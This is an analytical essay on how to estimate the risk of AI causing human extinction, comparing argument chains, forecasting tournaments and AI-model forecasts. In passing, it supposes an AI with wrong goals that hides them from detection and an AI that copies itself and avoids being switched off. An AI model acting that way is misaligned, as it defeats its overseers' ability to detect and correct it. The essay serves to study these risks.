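Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones. If Trump's chance had risen to 80% at every stage after the first, the total would have been 16%.

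Carlsmith himself warns about this mistake. He did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to fully imagine a world in which those steps have happened. Someone who pictures AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage may still be thinking of today's governments and today's AI when judging whether humans would regain control. He also notes that people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. Ten steps at 90% give only 35%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if researchers built dangerous systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

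To address this, he redid the calculation with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is weak confirmation, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. But he fairly defends the method by pointing out that someone who estimates the final outcome directly still has to assume something about each step, and readers can't see or challenge those assumptions.

The table makes it easier to see where people disagree. A reader who has watched AI agents spread since 2021 might set the first two steps to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9%. If the reader also accepts that safe systems are much harder to build, the total rises to 25%. To get close to Yudkowsky's 95%, the reader would also have to reject Carlsmith's view that people would have a good chance of preventing or containing the damage. Carlsmith expects early failures to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps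 international bans. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

### Many routes to one outcome

The argument for near certainty claims that extinction does not depend on one particular sequence of events. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote separately from their book, make four main claims about the danger:

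- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
- Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
- Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

From these claims they reach the same conclusion as the book. Their argument is also a chain, though a short one. The conclusion assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so the first claim can be taken as true, but the other three must all be true as well. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each of those three must be about 98.3% likely given the ones before it.

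Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has an argument for such confidence. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) considers whether AI that can do science and engineering at a human level would quickly outperform people. It calls this claim "disjunctive", which means that any one of several conditions would be enough to make it true. An AI might win through sheer speed, for example, or through its ability at mathematics. If there are n independent routes to an outcome and each has probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

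1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If there are five independent routes to extinction at 50% each, the chance that at least one happens is 97%. Completely refuting one route lowers that only to 94%. This is a good reply to sceptics who attack a single extinction scenario and think they have dealt with the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it (under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls"). A beginner who plays chess against the world champion has no idea which moves are coming but can be almost sure of losing. This argument is also a reply to Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone.

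The chess comparison is weak because chess players are already opponents, and the rules ensure that skill decides the result. The argument still has to prove that a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent, and that greater intelligence would bring decisive power in a world where experiments take time and factories need workers. If all five routes depend on one such assumption, and it has a 60% chance of being true, the 97% falls to 58%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 60%. The Fukushima generators also had a shared cause of failure, but ignoring it made an estimate too low instead of too high.

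There is also more than one way to survive. Even if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods, its goals might turn out to be compatible with human life, or people might detect the danger and stop it in time. If the listener thinks each of these has an 80% chance of not happening, independently of the other, the chance of extinction is 64%. For extinction to be 95% likely, each would need about a 97.5% chance of not happening.

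Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the failures are not independent, because an AI with the wrong goals might hide them, which would also make it harder to detect. This is a good point, and it raises the chance of extinction. But even if the two routes always failed together, these numbers would put that chance at 80%, which is still below 95%.

Carlsmith describes two further doubts about his own argument that apply more strongly to theirs. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong in ways their authors never discussed. He also says his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for being worried about AI. These doubts are reasons to put P(flawed) well above 1 in 1,000, even though neither identifies a false step, and they apply equally to sceptics who mostly talk to other sceptics.

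### A mathematician reads the argument

One way to estimate whether an argument is sound is to see how it looks to a capable outsider. In an October blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his attempt to think the question through. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998, had always worried more about climate change. He agreed to advise Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be about AI.

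In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. His main objection then was that an AI couldn't want to kill anyone unless it could want things at all. He now says that until recently he had only "layer-1" arguments, the ones that occur to people when they first consider a subject. Better-informed people have replies to these, critics have answers to the replies, and so on. The reply to his objection is that an AI doesn't need to feel desire to be dangerous. Bensinger and colleagues predict goal-oriented behaviour, and Carlsmith requires only that a system make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. A chess program does this within its game, whether or not it wants anything.

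Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected, but he writes that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. His reaction is some evidence that the argument is better than newcomers assume, so people who dismiss it with a layer-1 objection have a reason to look further. His reaction is much weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

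Suppose a capable newcomer would find no fatal flaw in 90% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones. If a listener thought the argument for a 99% chance of extinction was 50% likely to be sound, and the newcomer then found no flaw in it, the listener should raise that 50% to 60%. If the listener would put the chance of extinction at 10% were the argument flawed, their overall probability of extinction would rise from 54.5% to 63.4%.

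Gowers agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians have the right training to contribute. It is most useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But someone can accept every step of Yudkowsky and Soares's logic and still doubt their premises about systems nobody has built, and mathematicians have no special way to test those premises. Even specialists can miss a flaw in their own field, as the physicists did for five years while their collider was running.

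## Does a good record on short-run questions make an extinction forecast credible?

Someone who can't judge the arguments about superintelligence could instead look at who has been right about other things. Superforecasters have excellent records on events a few months or years away, and most of them think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and specialists, partly to learn whether good short-run forecasters agree about the rest of the century.

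### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from events in the next two years to human extinction by 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts again.

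The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted accurately what other participants would say. Even so, four months of argument barely moved either group. The final medians were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
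| Catastrophe from any cause (a tenth of humanity dies) | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but their extinction estimates differed by similar factors for AI (about eight) and nuclear war (about seven). People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how readily people expect disaster in general.

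The medians also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median reflects the views of those who were willing to debate extinction for four months.

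### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have fallen around the third percentile of participants.

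Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A good record on rare disasters may therefore show only that a forecaster usually expects nothing to happen.

The groups differed most on AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

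| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' numbers by about 65 to 1. But they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise, which favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

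The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields. They may have forecast AI better because they understood it, or only because they expect a lot from technology.

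The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A weak relationship could still exist, because even with all 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 would not reach significance, and luck plays a large part in anyone's score on 38 questions.

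A more basic reason to expect no correlation is that a question can separate two forecasters only if they answer it differently. If two people both give an event in 2024 a 30% chance, its outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster, however much they disagree about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes a similar finding, that the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

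Some forecasters with excellent records give higher numbers. Another comment points out that the Samotsvety team, which made the London forecast in 2022, and the Metaculus community both put the risk from AI above the average superforecaster's estimate. The commenter admits that these are a few examples from a small field in which people influence one another, but they are enough to show that forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates.

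The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

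### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. What they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

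Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Specialists also made some very large mistakes. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

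Todd's comparison is less systematic than the tournament's because he chose which forecasts to discuss. The result also supports his own argument from early 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, although he lists his own misses too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports less severe errors for a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is worrying because hacking is more directly connected with danger than the other skills in the survey.

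It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters underestimate the danger of AI because they underestimated its progress. Whether this follows depends on how they reached their low numbers:

P(extinction) = P(extinction | fast progress) × P(fast progress) + P(extinction | slow progress) × P(slow progress)

Here are two imaginary superforecasters who both say 0.38%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast progress | 10% | 90% |
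| Extinction if progress is fast | 3% | 0.4% |
| Extinction if progress is slow | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Estimate once fast progress is certain | 3% | 0.4% |

Person A thought AI would be dangerous if it came quickly, but based their extinction forecast on it coming slowly. If A learns that AI is coming quickly, A should move all the way to the experts' median. Person B thought people would cope with very capable AI, or that killing everyone is too hard, so the same news gives B hardly any reason to change their forecast.

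The real superforecasters probably include both types, but the speed of AI progress does not seem to be the main disagreement. The most and least worried participants already agreed on most short-run indicators. In the 2026 expert panel, assuming rapid progress only doubled the median risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Doubling 0.38% gives about 0.8%, still well below 3%.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have also been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. As Todd notes, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right. Extinction would be an effect on the world, so this record is more relevant to it than the record on test scores. But nearly everyone made the same forecast about the economy, so its success gives no reason to trust one group over another, and larger effects may still come later. The superforecasters'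 mistakes about AI are a good reason to raise their extinction estimates somewhat and to distrust any argument that assumes dangerous AI is far away.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record would fail to reveal a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks, even if researchers had far more than 38 answers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never reports less than 1%. She therefore overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000, and events that unlikely are the kind that matter here.

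Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts an honest forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of scoring better than one with a 1% floor. If the two answer different sets of questions, the number is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. The numbers are this large mostly because of luck in which questions each forecaster gets. A forecaster who happens to get many questions near 50% will score badly however good she is, and this noise is far larger than the effect of the 1% floor.

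Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, however, and then most of the noise cancels. Write ε for the floor. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε. On such a question, the honest forecaster's expected advantage in logarithmic score is approximately

p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.

Adding this up over p from 0 to ε gives the average advantage per question, counting all the questions on which the forecasters agree:

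ε² × (−1/4 + 1 − 1/2) = ε²/4.

The difference between their scores varies from question to question, almost entirely because of the rare occasions when an event with p below ε happens. The honest forecaster then loses ln(ε/p). Averaging the square of this loss, weighted by the chance p that it occurs, gives a variance that is also about ε²/4, or a standard deviation of ε/2. After N questions the expected lead is Nε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations:

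Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2, so N ≈ 11/ε².

With ε at 1%, that is roughly 100,000 questions, about a thousandth of the original figure. The same method works for the Brier score.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions for both | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

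The last row follows because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the others contribute nothing. Systematic exaggeration of rare risks can sometimes be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "empirically undetectable". Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and another gives their true probability of one in a million. If none of the events happens, the result favours the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

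In practice, a good record on short-run questions does little to make an extinction forecast credible. The tournament has answers to only 38 questions, most of them about technology or other ordinary developments. It would be worth assembling a thousand questions about rare events such as coups, earthquakes and bankruptcies, but researchers would still have to assume that skill at forecasting those carries over to superintelligence.

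Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates. Because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a wrong 0%, they think anyone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. But someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This is close to the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't inflated, because it is that person's credence in the event.

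### Scoring forecasters against one another

When no outcome is available, organisers can score people on how well they predict other forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a version called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can then score everyone within days, even on a question about 2100.

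Reciprocal scoring rewards a team for predicting another team's forecast. If a team expects the other to study the question carefully and get close to the truth, the best way to predict the other's answer is to study the question carefully too. Honest work is then an equilibrium, because no team gains by doing something else while the others keep to it. The organisers have to rule out other equilibria, such as collusion or a shared low-effort guess. In tests on the effects of COVID-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

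Extinction is a much harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor object that more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to study. The tournament's published medians also give future participants an easy number to copy. If every forecaster privately believes the risk is 0.01% but expects the others to repeat the published 0.38%, they will all write 0.38% and get perfect scores.

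This limits the support that one of the tournament's results appears to give to the low estimates. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

But people often assume that others think as they do, and that alone could produce the result. Suppose eight people in a group of ten put the risk at 1%, two put it at 20%, and each expects the rest to agree. The eight will predict the group's median perfectly, and the two will miss it by 19 percentage points. If eight had said 20% and two had said 1%, the pessimists would have been the better predictors. The true risk makes no difference in either case. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves advise treating such scores warily until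 they prove useful when checked against real outcomes.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the tournament, and Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, have long disagreed about whether tournaments are useful for forecasting disasters, though they initially agreed. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the size of the gain or loss varies. They also wrote, in a passage that *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes, that nobody knew how to design a tournament for probabilities below 1% and that nobody would live long enough to finish one.

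Seven years later, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called the use of superforecasting for such risks a "masquerade". Their complaint is easiest to see with a disaster of uncertain size. If X is the number of deaths and K is the threshold in the question, then

expected deaths from disasters above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

where the integral runs from K upwards. A tournament asks only for P(X > K). The integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as disasters get larger, and it can be much the bigger term.

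Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. If the chance of exceeding x deaths falls in proportion to 1/x^α, and deaths are capped at eight billion, the expected deaths from such wars are 150,000 when α is 3, about a million when α is 1, and about 18 million when α is 0.5. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts α well below 1 for both wars and pandemics. A government that knew only the 10% chance would have little idea how many deaths to prepare for.

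This is a strong objection to using yes-or-no questions for pandemics. It has less force for extinction, because extinction has a fixed size. If K is the whole population, no larger number of deaths is possible and the integral disappears. Expected deaths are then just the population multiplied by the probability, so for once the yes-or-no question is the right one. (People who also count the loss of future generations would multiply by a much larger number, but they too would need the probability.)

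In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that superforecasting was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that were neither obvious nor impossible to answer, and that it succeeded. It was not designed for extreme risks. They compare Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because the patient still can't see a predator miles away.

They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities. He recommends precaution against risks that could spread through a whole system, but admits that some claims of risk are frivolous. Separating the frivolous claims from the serious ones means judging how probable they are. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider.

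How much a forecaster's skill helps depends on how cautious a government wants to be. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, a superforecaster who must catch half of all real threats raises false alarms about 16% of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster does so for 31%. If they must catch 99% of real threats, the figures rise to 90% and 96%. A government that can't tolerate missing any threat will therefore get many false alarms even from the best forecasters.

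Taleb and colleagues answered by asking what a government would do differently if its estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. It would probably change very little. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen a better example, a president in the autumn of 2019 whose advisers raise their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

The two sides hardly disagree on the point that matters most for extinction. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who developed the superforecasters' methods, concede that nobody had tested whether superforecasters are good at judging tail risks. They also see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to test superforecasters on such risks, but its first results have not established whether they are good at judging them.

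### Forecasts by AI models

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. It collects catastrophe forecasts from four AI models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

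| Deadline | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median forecast of 6% for 2050 is three times the expert panel's figure. The models repeat their forecasts every week, which may be why Harford quoted a number below 5%. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

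The case for taking these numbers seriously rests on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI predicts real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, AIRO uses none of the systems that the institute named as level, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

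Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Many of the questions are also easy to answer from data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Models may also rely on the crowd's forecasts. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market price for each question, the model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

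*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports this last complaint. It found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the ForecastBench leaderboard did worse than the market price they had received with the question. None demonstrably beat it, including the superforecasters' median. Someone who copied the price would have looked like a superforecaster, but there is no such price to copy for extinction.

Other evaluations put AI close behind the best human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander estimated that top professionals on Metaculus still led AI by 36 points to 31 in July, and he expected AI to catch up in about six months. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review published in August, found that no claim of parity had yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage. Leakage occurs when a model picks up information from after the date of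 the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) identifies it as a common flaw in tests on past events. Leakage can raise a model's score on questions about 2025 without improving its forecasts for 2100.

It makes little difference to the credibility of AIRO's figures whether AI matched superforecasters in July or will do so a few months later. At best, parity gives the models the same standing as superforecasters, and in the tournament, short-run accuracy had no visible connection with beliefs about extinction. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI does best where data are plentiful and worst where they are sparse, which would put extinction among the subjects it is least suited to forecast.

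Matching superforecasters' accuracy on short-run questions does little to settle whether a long-run forecast is credible. The models roughly match that accuracy, but their catastrophe forecasts are close to the experts'. They give a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 20% from the experts and 9% from the superforecasters in 2022. For a catastrophe caused by AI, they give 12.3%, almost the same as the median AI expert's 12% in the tournament. The models know about four more years of rapid AI progress, but human experts on the 2026 panel, who also knew about those years, gave less than half as much.

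The four forecasts are also not independent. They come from models made by two companies and trained on much of the same text. During their research, the models can look up the tournament's and the panel's medians, and they might aim for those numbers, as a human forecaster might. The companies also train them in how to discuss the dangers of AI, which could push their estimates up or down.

The forecasts also imply a sudden increase in danger. The models give an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance in the first 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That leaves 0.46% for the remaining three years and four months, or about 0.14% a year, 14 times the risk in the first year. A large, imminent gain in AI capability could produce such a jump, but each model's forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of only 1.42 under the assumption that AI would be unusually capable by March 2027, at the top quarter of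 that model's expectations.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, will eventually give it a record of its own. That record will look longer than it is because AIRO forecasts weekly, and a model's 52 forecasts of the same incident in a year are predictions about only one event.

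## Why do informed experts stay so far apart, and how can their numbers be combined?

Short-run records can't settle which experts are right about extinction, and discussion may not settle it either. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people must hold identical probabilities if they share the same starting beliefs and know each other's current probabilities and rationality. Real experts don't share starting beliefs, so they can keep disagreeing without being irrational.

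### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the 2022 tournament suggested that the superforecasters had hardly changed their forecasts because they had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. In response, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

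The study's 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants came mostly through recommendations from people in the effective altruism movement and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

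The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
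| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The odds at the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 333 at the start and about 208 at the end. The discussions contributed little to even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they were responding to how governments and the public had reacted to AI. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

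Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the case for concern, left out the concerned participants' argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

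Experts in other fields can be just as stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together, which isn't possible for extinction.

### Which events would change their minds

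The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Nearly all will have answers by 2030. The best crux for closing the gap is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude that AI can work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

One fairly typical pair was a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, they expect to move further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%. If it is no, they expect to move to 0.196% and 19.4%. On average, given how likely they think each answer is, the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%.

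To be consistent, someone's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This limits how much they can expect to change their mind. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to being at 1% or above in 2030, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already adds 0.1% to the average. Likewise, someone at 99% can give at most a 10% chance to being at 90% or below by then.

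Several much-discussed developments turned out to matter little. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. AI has now solved some of the most famous ones. But in 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20%, so by their own account it gives neither side much reason to change their estimate. News can also move everyone's forecasts in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

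People can also disagree about which side an event would support. Ten participants said they would consider catastrophe more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said less likely, and four said they would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

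*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, such as whether AI will cause many deaths and governments will respond ineffectively. Experts cared more about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Only eight superforecasters took part, but the sceptics in the 2023 project also wanted demonstrations of danger and gave little weight to theory.

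### What they still disagreed about

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises in these disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the 2023 collaboration, definitions explained only part of the gap. Even when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, the medians were 1% and 32%. Moral differences don't seem to explain much of the gap, since several sceptics called even a 1% risk high. The participants disagreed mainly about causes: how fast AI will outgrow human control, whether it will acquire goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

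The two groups agreed much more about the longer term. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
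|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The median year in which concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for sceptics. Sceptics thought that robotics, the adoption of new technology and the last few tasks that need people would hold AI back for a long time.

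These expectations came partly from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that they need such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That reply is fair, but the sceptics' appeal to precedent is subject to the reference class problem.

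### Selection and motives

People choose between AI safety research and AI development partly based on how dangerous they already think AI is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 graduates think AI is very dangerous. Half of those 100 go into AI safety research, along with 1% of the other 900. The field gains 59 people, of whom 50, or 85%, are worried. If 2% of the worried graduates and 20% of the others join AI companies, 180 of the 182 new developers, or 99%, are not worried. Both majorities would arise regardless of how dangerous AI really is.

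Selection explains less about the views of people who change their minds after joining a field. For example, even if worried people tend to choose safety research, that can't explain Hinton's view.

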